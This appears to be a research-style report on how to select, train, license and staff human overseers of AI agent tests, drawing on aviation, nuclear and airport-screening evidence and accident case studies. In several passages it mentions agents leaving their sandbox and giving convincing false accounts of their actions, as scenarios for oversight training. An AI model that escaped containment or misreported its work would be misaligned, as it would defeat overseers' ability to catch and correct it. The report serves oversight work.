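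Casner and colleagues found a similar difference among airline pilots in 2014. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks involved, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

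Overseers depend almost entirely on skills of the second kind. Arthur's average covers many different tasks, so it doesn't show whether an overseer needs a refresher after three months or nine, but one course at hiring is unlikely to be enough. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which airport screeners needed recurrent computer-based training to keep their detection rates high. Pilots and reactor operators have to requalify at fixed intervals, so their employers don't have to guess when skills have faded.

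### Training people to speak up

An overseer who recognises a problem may still hesitate to tell a senior colleague that an expensive run has to stop. Airlines address similar hesitation with crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information, question decisions and use everyone's knowledge. They introduced it after accidents in which someone in the cockpit noticed the danger but did not get the captain to act.

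Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations of this training and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. They had too little data to judge whether the training prevented accidents. Airline accidents are so rare that a study would need a very large number of flights to detect a difference.

Hospitals have adopted similar training, and patients are harmed often enough for studies to measure its effect. In 2016 Ashley Hughes and colleagues pooled more than a hundred studies of team training in healthcare. They found an effect of 0.67 standard deviations on behaviour at work and 0.37 on results such as patient outcomes. The average trained person therefore behaved better than about 75% of untrained people, and the average result with training was better than about 64% of results without it. Many of the studies compared the same staff before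 and after a course, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the improvement.

Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) compared US veterans' hospitals that had trained their staff with others that had not yet done so. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in a year at the 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at the 34 others. The hospitals weren't chosen at random, and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists, so better communication may not explain the whole difference.

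There is therefore good evidence that this training changes behaviour, and reasonably encouraging evidence that it reduces harm. An AI test team could copy the most relevant part by having a junior overseer practise stopping a run while an instructor, playing the project lead, argues for continuing it. This practice would be of little use if the overseer had no authority to stop runs on the job.

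### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images both to train screeners and to measure their performance, a method called threat image projection. When screeners flag a fictional threat, they immediately see a message that it was fictional. At many European airports, screeners whose performance falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before they can resume work.

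Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to judge 600 of these images. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 34% looked unrealistic. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, and sometimes it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

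Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the planted threats on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, because unrealistic threats are easier to spot. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on planted threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test. But a hit rate doesn't include false alarms, so a screener could raise it by flagging more bags.

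It is harder to tell at an airport whether planting targets improves detection or only measures it, because screeners also receive training and feedback. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using students who searched for a letter T among Ls. In one experiment, 25 of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained very rare.

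The researchers interpret this as better sensitivity rather than a looser criterion. Thomson's objection about low false-alarm rates applies here, since the students' rate was about 1%, but a later eye-tracking experiment supports the interpretation better. Detection rose from 68% to 76% with planted targets, mainly because students were less likely to miss a target by never looking at it. They looked first at letters that resembled the target planted most often, but did not inspect more of the display before giving up.

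That habit also limits the benefit. When students searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of the letters, the students got no better at detecting the other. A team that always plants the same kind of credential theft in its logs could train its overseers to find credential theft without improving their ability to find sabotage.

Becker and colleagues conclude that planting targets works by making them seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. If so, occasional planted items may be enough to track performance but too few to improve it. In their first experiment, planting raised the share of displays containing a target from 10% to 25%. Few test teams could add that many false problems to a live run.

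People may also learn to recognise planted failures by how they were made. An artificial log entry could have an odd timestamp or resemble the writing of the engineer who created it, and an overseer who catches it for that reason hasn't learned to recognise misconduct. Worse, someone who has seen many planted failures might dismiss a real one as another test. Airports partly avoid this because screeners have to flag an image before they learn that the threat was fictional. An AI company should likewise have overseers treat every suspicious action as real until the system tells them otherwise.

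### A practice course for overseers of AI agents

None of these experiments involved people overseeing AI agents, so the following advice is an inference from other kinds of work. Overseers should probably practise on recordings of real agent failures and normal runs, without being told which is which. Only some of the failures should trigger an automatic alarm, and in some the agent should give a convincing but false account of what it did, because practice with one kind of failure did not prepare people for another.

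The same misconduct should also appear in different forms and at different points in a run. An agent might leave its permitted area through a shell command in one recording and through a browser or a script in another. Normal runs should include strange but harmless actions, so that trainees have to learn to tell them from misconduct and instructors can count false alarms as well as hits. Instructors should give little weight to speed at first, because Landman's better-prepared pilots were slower during practice.

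Trainees can't learn to stop a live run from a recording, so they also need a simulated run with working controls. The final sessions should have few or no failures, so that trainees don't expect frequent failures when they start a real watch.

Another weakness of recordings is that they contain only failures somebody has already found. Specialists could write new failures, but these might reflect their own habits. A company could check how far its training generalises by leaving one type of failure out of the course and planting it in the final test. If trainees catch the types they practised on but miss that one, they have learned a list of known problems, and the company should not rely on them to notice new ones.

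## How pilots and reactor operators earn and keep their licences

Reactor operators and airline pilots must pass tests before they start work and keep passing them for as long as they do the job. In the United States, the NRC licenses reactor operators and the FAA licenses pilots. Both agencies have had to decide practical questions that a company training overseers would also face, such as who writes the examination and what to do with someone who has been away for six months.

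### Training a reactor operator

A reactor operator works the controls, and a senior reactor operator may also direct other operators. For either licence, the July 2026 text in eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* requires the plant to ask the NRC to examine the applicant, and to certify that it needs another operator and that the applicant has finished the plant's training.

Industry guidelines set the education and experience that trainees need, and the NRC accepts that graduates of an accredited programme have met them. Time on a military reactor can count towards the required experience. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, the handbook its examiners follow, lets the agency check how long the person held a reactor post, rather than how long they served. Training usually takes a year and a half or more, and trainees move between the classroom, the simulator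 and shifts beside licensed operators.

Before applying for a licence, a trainee reactor operator must make at least five control changes large enough to have a clear effect on the reactor. Trainees can do this at their own plant or in a simulator, which usually copies that plant's control room. If they use the simulator, its model of the reactor must match the most recent load of fuel. People training directly for a senior licence get no credit for supervising while somebody else makes the change. An AI company could apply a similar rule by counting only the approvals and stops that a trainee personally decided on.

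Most plants design their courses by what the NRC calls a systems approach to training. The plant analyses the job task by task, writes objectives that state what a trainee should be able to do, builds the course around them, and tests trainees against them. It then watches how graduates perform at work and revises the course. For an overseer, an instructor could teach and mark the objective "given a shell command and the list of permitted systems, decide whether the command would reach outside the list", whereas "understand sandbox security" would be too vague.

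The course and the examination both draw on the same job analysis, so if the analysis omits a task, trainees won't be taught it or tested on it. Nuclear plants can correct omissions because examiners also use the reports that plants file after incidents. Companies testing AI agents have only a few years of incidents to learn from, so their job analyses will have more gaps.

### The written examination and the operating test

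The written examination for a reactor operator has 75 questions and lasts six hours. The pass mark is 80%, and examiners don't round up. Applicants for a senior licence answer another 25 questions in three more hours. They need 80% overall and at least 70% on the senior questions. Someone who answered all 75 operator questions and 17 of the senior ones correctly would score 92% and still fail. With the separate pass mark, applicants can't use good technical knowledge to make up for weakness in the senior operator's duties. An AI overseer who reads code well but hesitates to stop a run could likewise score well on average.

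The operating test has two parts. In one, the walkthrough, a first-time applicant performs or simulates 15 tasks, mostly in the control room or simulator. On some tasks the normal method won't work, and the applicant has to find the alternative in the plant's procedures. Some have a strict time limit, and on the others applicants get at least twice the time the task should take. They may consult the plant's documents but must know certain things from memory, including the first actions to take in an emergency.

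In the second part, applicants work as a crew through two or three simulated scenarios, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Examiners mark communication as well as technical skill. An applicant who notices a colleague's mistake and doesn't correct it may share the blame. If a colleague catches an applicant's mistake in time, the examiner still counts it against the applicant, because each applicant is licensed individually.

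In each scenario, examiners identify critical tasks and define in advance what counts as failing them. The NRC gives "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump" as an example of a bad standard, because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met it. "Stop the run if the agent leaves the sandbox" has the same defect. A usable standard would set a deadline, such as stopping the run before the agent sends a second command to the outside system.

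Plants may write the examinations themselves, subject to NRC approval, and may mark the written part. This saves the agency work but gives the employer an opportunity to teach to the test. The NRC therefore bars anyone with detailed knowledge of an examination from coaching the applicants who will take it. Anyone given that knowledge must sign a security agreement before seeing the examination and again afterwards. A small AI safety team may have only one person able to write realistic failures, and that person is probably also its best instructor. Exchanging test material with another company or a government institute could allow that person to keep teaching.

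An applicant who fails can reapply after two months, then after a further six months, and after that only every two years. Each time, the plant has to describe the extra training the applicant has had. An applicant who failed only one part can ask to be excused from repeating the other.

Applicants taking the operating test know that something will go wrong within the hour, so the test measures whether they can diagnose a fault and respond to it. It gives almost no information on whether they would notice the same fault in the tenth hour of a quiet night, which is a large omission for anyone hoping to use the test as a model.

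### Pass rates

Most applicants pass. According to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, at least 70% of written examinations over ten years had no failures, and over 90% had two or fewer. Applicants fail the written examination more often than the operating test.

These figures are for whole sittings, and they imply a high pass rate for individuals. If ten people sat each examination and each had the same independent chance of passing, that chance would have to be about 96.5% for 70% of sittings to have no failures. With five people at each sitting, it would have to be about 93%.

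A high pass rate could mean that the training is good, that the examination is easy, or that plants hold back anyone likely to fail. The last is certainly part of the reason, because a manager has to certify each applicant and people who drop out of training never take the examination. To judge how demanding the whole route is, we would need to know what proportion of the people who start it get a licence. A validity study could test whether people who score higher become better operators, but it would suffer from severe range restriction (too narrow a spread of scores), since nearly everyone who gets a licence has scored between 80% and 100%.

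The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) judged the agency's oversight "effective, efficient, and reliable" but found gaps and unclear passages in the handbook. The audit examined how the process is administered and did not set out to establish whether people who pass the examination run reactors more safely. NRC staff decided that none of the gaps was urgent, and they aim to publish a draft revision by June 2028.

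### Keeping the licence

A reactor operator's licence lasts six years, covers only the plant named on it, and ends if the holder leaves the company. An experienced operator who moves to a similar plant can ask the NRC to waive the examinations. The agency has accepted 520 hours of licensed work within the preceding two years as enough experience for a waiver.

To keep a licence active, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. A shift counts only if the operator fills a post that the plant's rules require a licensed person to hold and carries out its duties, so time spent in the control room as an extra observer doesn't count.

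Before they resume, operators who fall short must complete 40 hours on shift under the direction of a licensed operator, in the position they are returning to. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and every shift handover procedure. The operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, and this rule gives someone returning from a long absence a week to do the same.

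Operators also requalify continuously, in training cycles of no more than two years. They take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination every cycle. Those who fail may have to complete more training before they return to duty. The regulation lists 27 operations and faults to practise, some every year, such as loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years, such as failure of an automatic control system. Plants can depart from the list if the NRC approves a programme based on their own job analysis. The programme must also keep operators up to date with changes to the plant.

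A reactor changes little in two years, while an AI company may replace its agent, its monitoring software and its sandbox within a few months. If overseers' qualifications were as specific as a reactor operator's, they would lapse with every major release. A more practical system would give overseers a short check whenever the stop controls or the agent's abilities change, and a full examination at longer intervals.

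### How many people must be in the room

Federal rules prevent a plant from leaving one licence holder to do everything. With one reactor running, a plant must have at least two senior operators and two operators on shift. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC also required a shift technical adviser, someone with engineering training who helps the crew work out what is happening. The adviser can think about the plant as a whole while the others are busy with switches and procedures.

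These numbers suit large reactors that need people to act in an emergency. In 2021, NuScale, a designer of small reactors, persuaded the NRC to accept three licensed operators for up to 12 reactors run from one control room. Its reactors can shut down and cool themselves without human help, and the company had tested crews in demanding simulator scenarios to show that three people could cope.

The same method would suit AI tests, where nobody knows how many agents one overseer can watch. A company could run simulated tests with 5, 10 and 20 agents, plant several problems at once, and see when overseers start to miss them. NuScale also justified a small crew by arguing that the system stays safe if everyone in the control room does nothing. That argument would be much harder to make for an AI test, because it would be true only if the sandbox contained the agents.

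### Certificates, ratings and checks for airline pilots

A US airline pilot first earns a private pilot's certificate, then an instrument rating for flying in cloud, and then a commercial certificate, which usually takes 250 hours of flying and allows the holder to be paid. Most then work as flight instructors or in other small-aircraft jobs until they have enough hours for an airline transport pilot certificate. That certificate also requires a course with 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in a simulator, a written test with a pass mark of 70%, and a practical test.

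Pilots of jets and other large aircraft also need a type rating, a separate qualification for each model or family of models. They normally earn it in a full-motion simulator and then fly passengers under the supervision of a check pilot. They already hold the required licence and rating during those flights, but the airline doesn't yet pair them with an ordinary captain.

| | US reactor operator | US airline pilot |
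|---|---|---|
| Written pass mark | 80% | 70% |
| Valid for | One plant | One aircraft type, for each rating |
| Expiry | Six years, or on leaving the company | None, but lapses in checks or medicals ground the pilot |
| Recent practice | 56 to 60 hours on shift each quarter | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days |
| Return after a lapse | 40 supervised hours on shift | Three supervised take-offs and landings, one with a simulated engine failure |
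| Repeated checks | Operating test every year, written examination every two years | Captains: simulator check every year, a second simulator session between checks, and a yearly check on a real flight |

The two professions measure recent practice differently. A reactor operator can meet the nuclear requirement with five uneventful shifts, while a pilot who spent 80 hours cruising but never landed the aircraft would not meet the airline one. The pilots' rule is the better model for overseers, because an overseer can easily log 60 hours without having to decide whether something is wrong. A rule for overseers could require them to have judged a certain number of suspicious actions, real or planted, in the past three months.

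Traditional pilot checks follow a fixed list of manoeuvres, which encourages the predictable practice that Casner and his colleagues criticised. Since 1990 the FAA has let airlines replace the list with an Advanced Qualification Program. The airline analyses the job much as nuclear plants do. It then trains whole crews in realistic flights and collects data on their performance. It also tests crews on some manoeuvres at the start of a simulator visit, before they have practised them. These "first look" results show how much skill pilots have kept since their last visit. If most crews still fly a manoeuvre well, the airline can practise it less often and use the time for something they have forgotten.

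Under evidence-based training, which the International Civil Aviation Organization set out in a 2013 manual, airlines use accident reports, flight recorder data and notes from cockpit observers to choose what pilots practise. An AI company could add a first look at very little cost by having overseers spend the first half-hour of a refresher reviewing a log they have not seen before. The company would then learn whether its refreshers are too far apart.

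### The 1,500-hour rule

Until 2013 a first officer, the second pilot in an airliner, could start work at a US airline with a commercial certificate and about 250 flight hours. After the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in 2009, Congress required first officers to hold the airline transport certificate too, which normally means 1,500 hours. Certain kinds of training can replace up to half of those hours. Military pilots need 750, graduates with a bachelor's degree from an approved aviation programme need 1,000, and those with a two-year aviation degree need 1,250.

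The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, defends the rule. It argues that new pilots need time to experience bad weather, equipment trouble and their own mistakes before they carry passengers, and that a first officer must be able to take over if the captain collapses. It also points to the sharp fall in airline deaths after the law passed. Regional airlines have mostly opposed the rule, saying it shrinks the supply of pilots and leads them to build up hours in the wrong kind of flying. Someone who tows advertising banners on clear days for a thousand hours learns little about working in a two-person crew or managing a jet's automation. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours. Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA at the time, told Congress that adding hours without regard to their quality was not the right way to make pilots more proficient.

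The most direct evidence comes from a series of studies of how new pilots did in airline training. In the first, published in 2010, Guy Smith, Elizabeth Bjerke and colleagues examined the records of 2,156 pilots hired by six regional airlines. Pilots with 500 to 1,000 hours, those with aviation degrees and those who had worked as instructors were among those who needed the least extra training and were most likely to finish. In a later study in the series, pilots hired after the law took effect had more hours than those hired before it but did worse in training.

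These results are evidence against the idea that more hours reliably make a better trainee, but they don't show that hours do harm. An airline that hired someone with 600 hours probably saw other strengths in them, while some applicants with 3,000 hours may have had trouble finding a job elsewhere. After 2013, airlines were also short of applicants and may have accepted weaker ones. Many of the researchers worked at universities that train pilots, so they had an interest in the answer. Like most research on pilot selection, these studies measured success in training rather than on the job.

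When the FAA issued the 1,500-hour rule in 2013, it could not find a measurable relationship between the requirement and accidents. But in 2022 it refused to let Republic Airways hire graduates of the airline's own academy at 750 hours, and Congress kept the rule when it renewed the agency's powers in 2024. European airlines hire first officers with around 200 hours, after a long structured course, and also have a very good safety record. That makes it hard to believe that 1,500 hours is necessary, but an airline that hires pilots with fewer hours can't rely on a weak course.

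Much of the appeal of an hours requirement is that it is easy to check and hard to dispute. But hours would measure an overseer's experience less well than a pilot's, because every flight includes a take-off and a landing, while most hours of monitoring involve no trouble. Suppose agents seriously misbehave at random, on average once in every 500 hours of monitoring. After 1,500 hours, the average overseer would have seen three cases, but about one in twenty would have seen none and would look just as experienced on paper.

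### New rules for advanced reactors

In 2026 the NRC created a way to run some reactors without individually licensed operators. The new rules, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The rules are optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports that the older routes remain open. Operators at existing plants are therefore unaffected unless their owners switch.

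Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes a new category, the generally licensed reactor operator, for certain plants, such as those that don't rely on people to carry out core safety functions. The regulation authorises anyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not have to license each person individually. These operators still need training and testing, but the company does much more of the work of deciding who is ready.

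The NRC has thus tied the strictness of licensing to how much depends on the operator. This is sensible if the engineers are right that the plant can stay safe without operator action. If they are wrong, the plant will depend on operators who have had less outside scrutiny. AI companies face a similar temptation to relax standards for overseers because the sandbox is supposed to be secure, but OpenAI's sandbox was also supposed to be secure in July 2026 and turned out not to be.

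The rules for existing plants may change too. In September the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules that would, among other things, "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The public had 30 days from publication to comment, and the proposal does not appear to be final as of early December.

### Licensing and the safety record

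US reactors have had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979, and US airlines went almost 16 years after the Colgan crash without another disaster of that size. Licensing rules became stricter after both accidents, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other safety changes. Nuclear plants also redesigned their control rooms, rewrote their emergency procedures and began sharing reports of minor incidents. Airlines installed better warnings of high ground and nearby aircraft. The law that brought in the 1,500-hour rule also led to new rules on fatigue and stall training, so comparing accident rates before and after it can't isolate the effect of the hours requirement.

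Evidence other than accident rates supports some parts of these regimes. Arthur's pooled results showed that skills fade without practice, so repeated checks make sense even if nobody can prove that a yearly check prevents more accidents than one every 18 months. The evidence for the specific numbers is much weaker. Nobody has shown that an operator needs 56 hours a quarter rather than 40 to stay proficient, or that 80% is the right pass mark. An AI company that copied these numbers would be relying on the regulators' judgement, which deserves some respect, rather than on measurements.

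An AI company could also use planted problems to compare refresher schedules, an experiment that the NRC and the FAA would find very difficult. It could randomly assign half of its overseers to a refresher every three months and the other half to one every six. If the true detection rates were 70% and 60%, it would need about 350 planted problems in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With ten overseers in each group, that is 35 problems per person, or about three a month for a year. In practice it would need more, because results from the same person tend to be correlated.

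## Accident investigations from cockpits and control rooms

Experienced people sometimes miss serious trouble or make it worse. Official investigators recorded in detail how this happened in the following seven cases, which took place in cockpits, reactor control rooms and an airport tower. Nearly everyone involved held a valid licence and had passed the required checks. In some cases nobody was paying attention. In others, people saw the evidence but misread it or reacted wrongly. In two, the organisation that put them in that position was mainly at fault.

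### Northwest 188: two pilots distracted at once

On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines Airbus was flying from San Diego to Minneapolis with 144 passengers. The pilots had little to do except answer the radio and start the descent on time. They opened their laptops and discussed a new crew-scheduling system, missed calls from air traffic controllers for more than an hour, and flew more than 100 miles past the airport. They realised their mistake only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land, and they turned back and landed safely.

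Both pilots had thousands of hours of experience and denied having slept. Investigators could not fully check this because the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, blamed the crew for failing to monitor the radio, the instruments and the flight's progress. The FAA revoked their licences.

This was a failure of attention alone, since any pilot who had looked at the map display would have known what to do. The first officer should have been checking on the captain, but the same conversation distracted them both. The flight attendant's call worked much like the telephone call that restored the attention of Mackworth's volunteers. A test team could have someone outside the room call the overseers at irregular times with a question they can answer only by looking at the log.

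### Three Mile Island and Asiana 214: a wrong picture of the machine

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

The operators had to notice the leak. A light on the panel went out when the valve received an electrical signal to close, but they took this to mean that the valve had closed. The water level in one tank also rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted.

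The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that deficient training had left the staff unprepared, and that their mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. The four men on shift had all worked on Navy reactors. BTW Media's *three mile island control room instrumentation accountability* reports that the commission also found the plant's operators did better than the national average in licensing. Stricter selection would therefore probably have put much the same people on shift.

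Another crew had already faced the same fault in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, wrote in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the first twenty minutes were virtually identical to those at Three Mile Island. He then realised what was happening, and the plant escaped core damage. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, which gave its crew more time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors later warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might cut off the cooling water too early, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

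At Three Mile Island, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift helped identify the leak, and the crew closed a backup valve. Unlike the crew, he had not spent two hours fitting each new reading into a mistaken explanation. This is a reason to bring in a fresh overseer when a run becomes confusing, and to have that person read the raw log before hearing the team's theory. The plant's panel light showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed. Similarly, a screen that displays "stop command sent" during an AI test does not show whether the agent has stopped.

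The pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 misunderstood their automation while landing a Boeing 777 at San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. The captain at the controls had almost 10,000 flight hours but fewer than 50 on the 777. When the aircraft was too high, he selected an autopilot mode that would have made it climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. He believed the automatic throttle would still control the aircraft's speed, but it stopped doing so in that combination of settings.

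The speed fell to about 103 knots, when it should have been 137. Airline procedure required the crew to abandon a landing that was not stable by 500 feet, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. The tail struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

The captain was flying beside an instructor who was on his first trip as an instructor, and a third pilot behind them had called out that they were descending too fast. The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, monitoring speed poorly and reacting late. It also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for explaining the automation badly. It judged that fatigue had probably worsened the pilots' performance. They had flown overnight from Seoul, where it was about 3:30 a.m. when they crashed.

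Overseers could make a similar mistake with the software that controls an agent's permissions, for example by turning on automatic approval for a single step without realising that it stays on for the rest of the run. They need practice with how these settings combine, and a display that always shows which protections are active.

### Colgan 3407 and Air France 447: a sudden handover

On the night of 12 February 2009, the pilots of Colgan Air Flight 3407 had to watch their speed as they approached Buffalo, New York, to land. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. After the captain reduced engine power, the plane slowed from about 180 knots to 131 in under half a minute. The speed display showed the danger, but neither pilot reacted.

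The control column then shook to warn of a stall, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward. An automatic system pushed the nose down, and he pulled against that too. The aircraft crashed about 27 seconds after the warning began, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

The pilots had been chatting about their flying experience, despite a rule against conversation unrelated to the flight below 10,000 feet. Neither had slept properly. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle, sleeping on two cargo flights and later in the airline's crew room. The captain had logged into a company computer at 3:10 a.m. and again at 7:26 a.m., and a colleague saw him asleep in the crew room that morning.

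NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) says that fatigue probably impaired both pilots, but that the board could not determine how much this contributed to the accident. Deborah Hersman, who then chaired the board, wanted to list fatigue as a contributing factor, but her two colleagues disagreed. The split shows how hard it is to prove that fatigue caused a particular mistake, even with recordings and a detailed account of the pilots' previous three days.

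The NTSB named the captain's response to the warning as the probable cause, and the crew's failure to monitor speed as a contributing factor. It found that the airline's training had not fully prepared pilots for an unexpected stall. The captain had failed three flight tests before Colgan hired him, only one of which he had disclosed, and he failed two more checks at the airline. The NTSB criticised Colgan for not using all available information about its pilots' records.

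Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected because it had no reliable speed readings, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. The captain had just left for a rest. The co-pilots needed to recognise that the readings were wrong and hold the aircraft steady until the readings recovered, which took about a minute.

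Instead, the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, then stalled. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three worked out that the aircraft had stalled. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after his return, killing all 228 people on board.

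In their 2012 final report, the French investigators found that neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude. They could not establish how well the crew had slept in Rio. They also found that the stall warning was confusing. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer treated it as invalid, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, even though that was the right thing to do.

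Neither crew had practised the emergency in the form it took. Casner and Landman found the same weakness in predictable drills. Where pausing an agent is safe, a test team could train overseers to respond to any alarm they don't understand by pausing the run before diagnosing the problem. Overseers would need to practise this often enough to do it while startled.

### Peach Bottom: a crew that stopped watching

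Operators at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania nuclear plant, were supposed to watch the controls of two reactors around the clock. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that over at least five months, control room staff, including supervisors, had at times slept or neglected their duties, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) adds that operators played video games and sometimes left the control room area unattended. These lapses did not lead to an accident.

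The NRC had a warning two years earlier, when one of its inspectors saw an operator at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he was only pretending to be asleep to fool the inspector. Testimony filed with a memo, *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987), describes the exchange. The memo itself records, but does not confirm, a third-hand claim that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector.

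After Philadelphia Electric Company's nuclear operators slept on the job, the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 current or former operators $500 to $1,000 each. These were the first such penalties for individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) attributes the problem mainly to corporate managers' failure to know about it and correct it. An NRC list of failures in the Gutierrez file includes too few staff, excessive overtime, a dead-end career path and a lack of feedback to operators about their performance.

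The agency let most of the remaining operators keep their licences after retraining, partly because they had strong technical knowledge, so a harder examination would not have kept them out. Limits on overtime might have reduced the sleeping, but tiredness does not explain why operators played video games. They had little reason to watch the panels when their supervisors were doing the same things and nobody reviewed how well they did the job. Stello records that the company later began promoting people for performance instead of seniority. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that it also changed the shift rotation and brought in less comfortable chairs.

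### The 2025 Washington collision: one controller, two jobs

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. A controller in the tower needed to notice that the helicopter, flying south along the Potomac River, was converging with the jet, which was turning towards a different runway. He was directing both aeroplanes and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to assign the helicopters to another controller.

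*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board chairwoman's testimony to Congress, reports that the controller was handling about ten aircraft and felt "a little overwhelmed" ten to fifteen minutes before the collision. He thought about asking for his combined jobs to be separated but didn't, because a helicopter left the area. The number of aircraft then rose to 12, and in the last two minutes he and the pilots exchanged 29 radio transmissions.

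The helicopter crew had told the controller they could see the jet and would stay clear of it. Pilots at this airport often made that promise and kept it, so he had little reason to expect a conflict. About 20 seconds before the collision, just after an automatic alert, he asked the crew whether they could still see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch as he spoke, which blocked part of the instruction. He did not warn the jet's pilots or order either aircraft to turn.

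An assistant was supposed to help the controller watch for conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor, who decided when to separate the two jobs, had been working for over four hours, more than two of them as supervisor. He said afterwards that there had been only one helicopter at a time, but at one point there had been five.

Homendy reports that the controllers and the supervisor were probably not short of sleep, but the NTSB thought that the supervisor's long time on position, along with complacency, had reduced his alertness. Under their union agreement, controllers should not work more than two hours without a break. Managers enforce this strictly, but the agreement does not cover supervisors. The NTSB recommended limits for them too. An AI company that rotates its overseers should also rotate the person who decides when they need help.

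The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach as the first cause, followed by the agency's failure to review the route and act on warnings. The board also blamed the helicopter crew for not keeping clear of the jet, and the Army for not making sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. It treated the tower team's high workload as a further cause, not the main one.

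A separate helicopter controller might have spotted the conflict sooner, but some controllers preferred to combine the jobs because that meant less coordination. More generally, people who are becoming overloaded also become worse at judging whether they need help. A test team should therefore decide in advance how many agents one overseer can watch, and automatically add a second overseer above that limit.

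### Which remedies might have helped

The table below sorts the cases by main failure and gives a rough judgement of whether each remedy would have changed the outcome. These judgements are inferences from the investigations, not the investigators' findings.

| | Main failure | Better selection | Different training | Rest or time limits | Another watcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest 188 | Attention | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely, if outside the cockpit |
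| Three Mile Island | Recognition | Unlikely | Likely | Unclear | Likely, if newly arrived |
| Asiana 214 | Recognition | Unlikely | Likely | Possibly | Possibly, if more assertive |
| Colgan 3407 | Attention and response | Possibly | Likely | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Air France 447 | Recognition and response | Unlikely | Likely | Unclear | Possibly, if present from the start |
| Peach Bottom | Organisation | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Likely, if independent |
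| Washington | Organisation | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly, for the supervisor | Possibly, for the helicopters |

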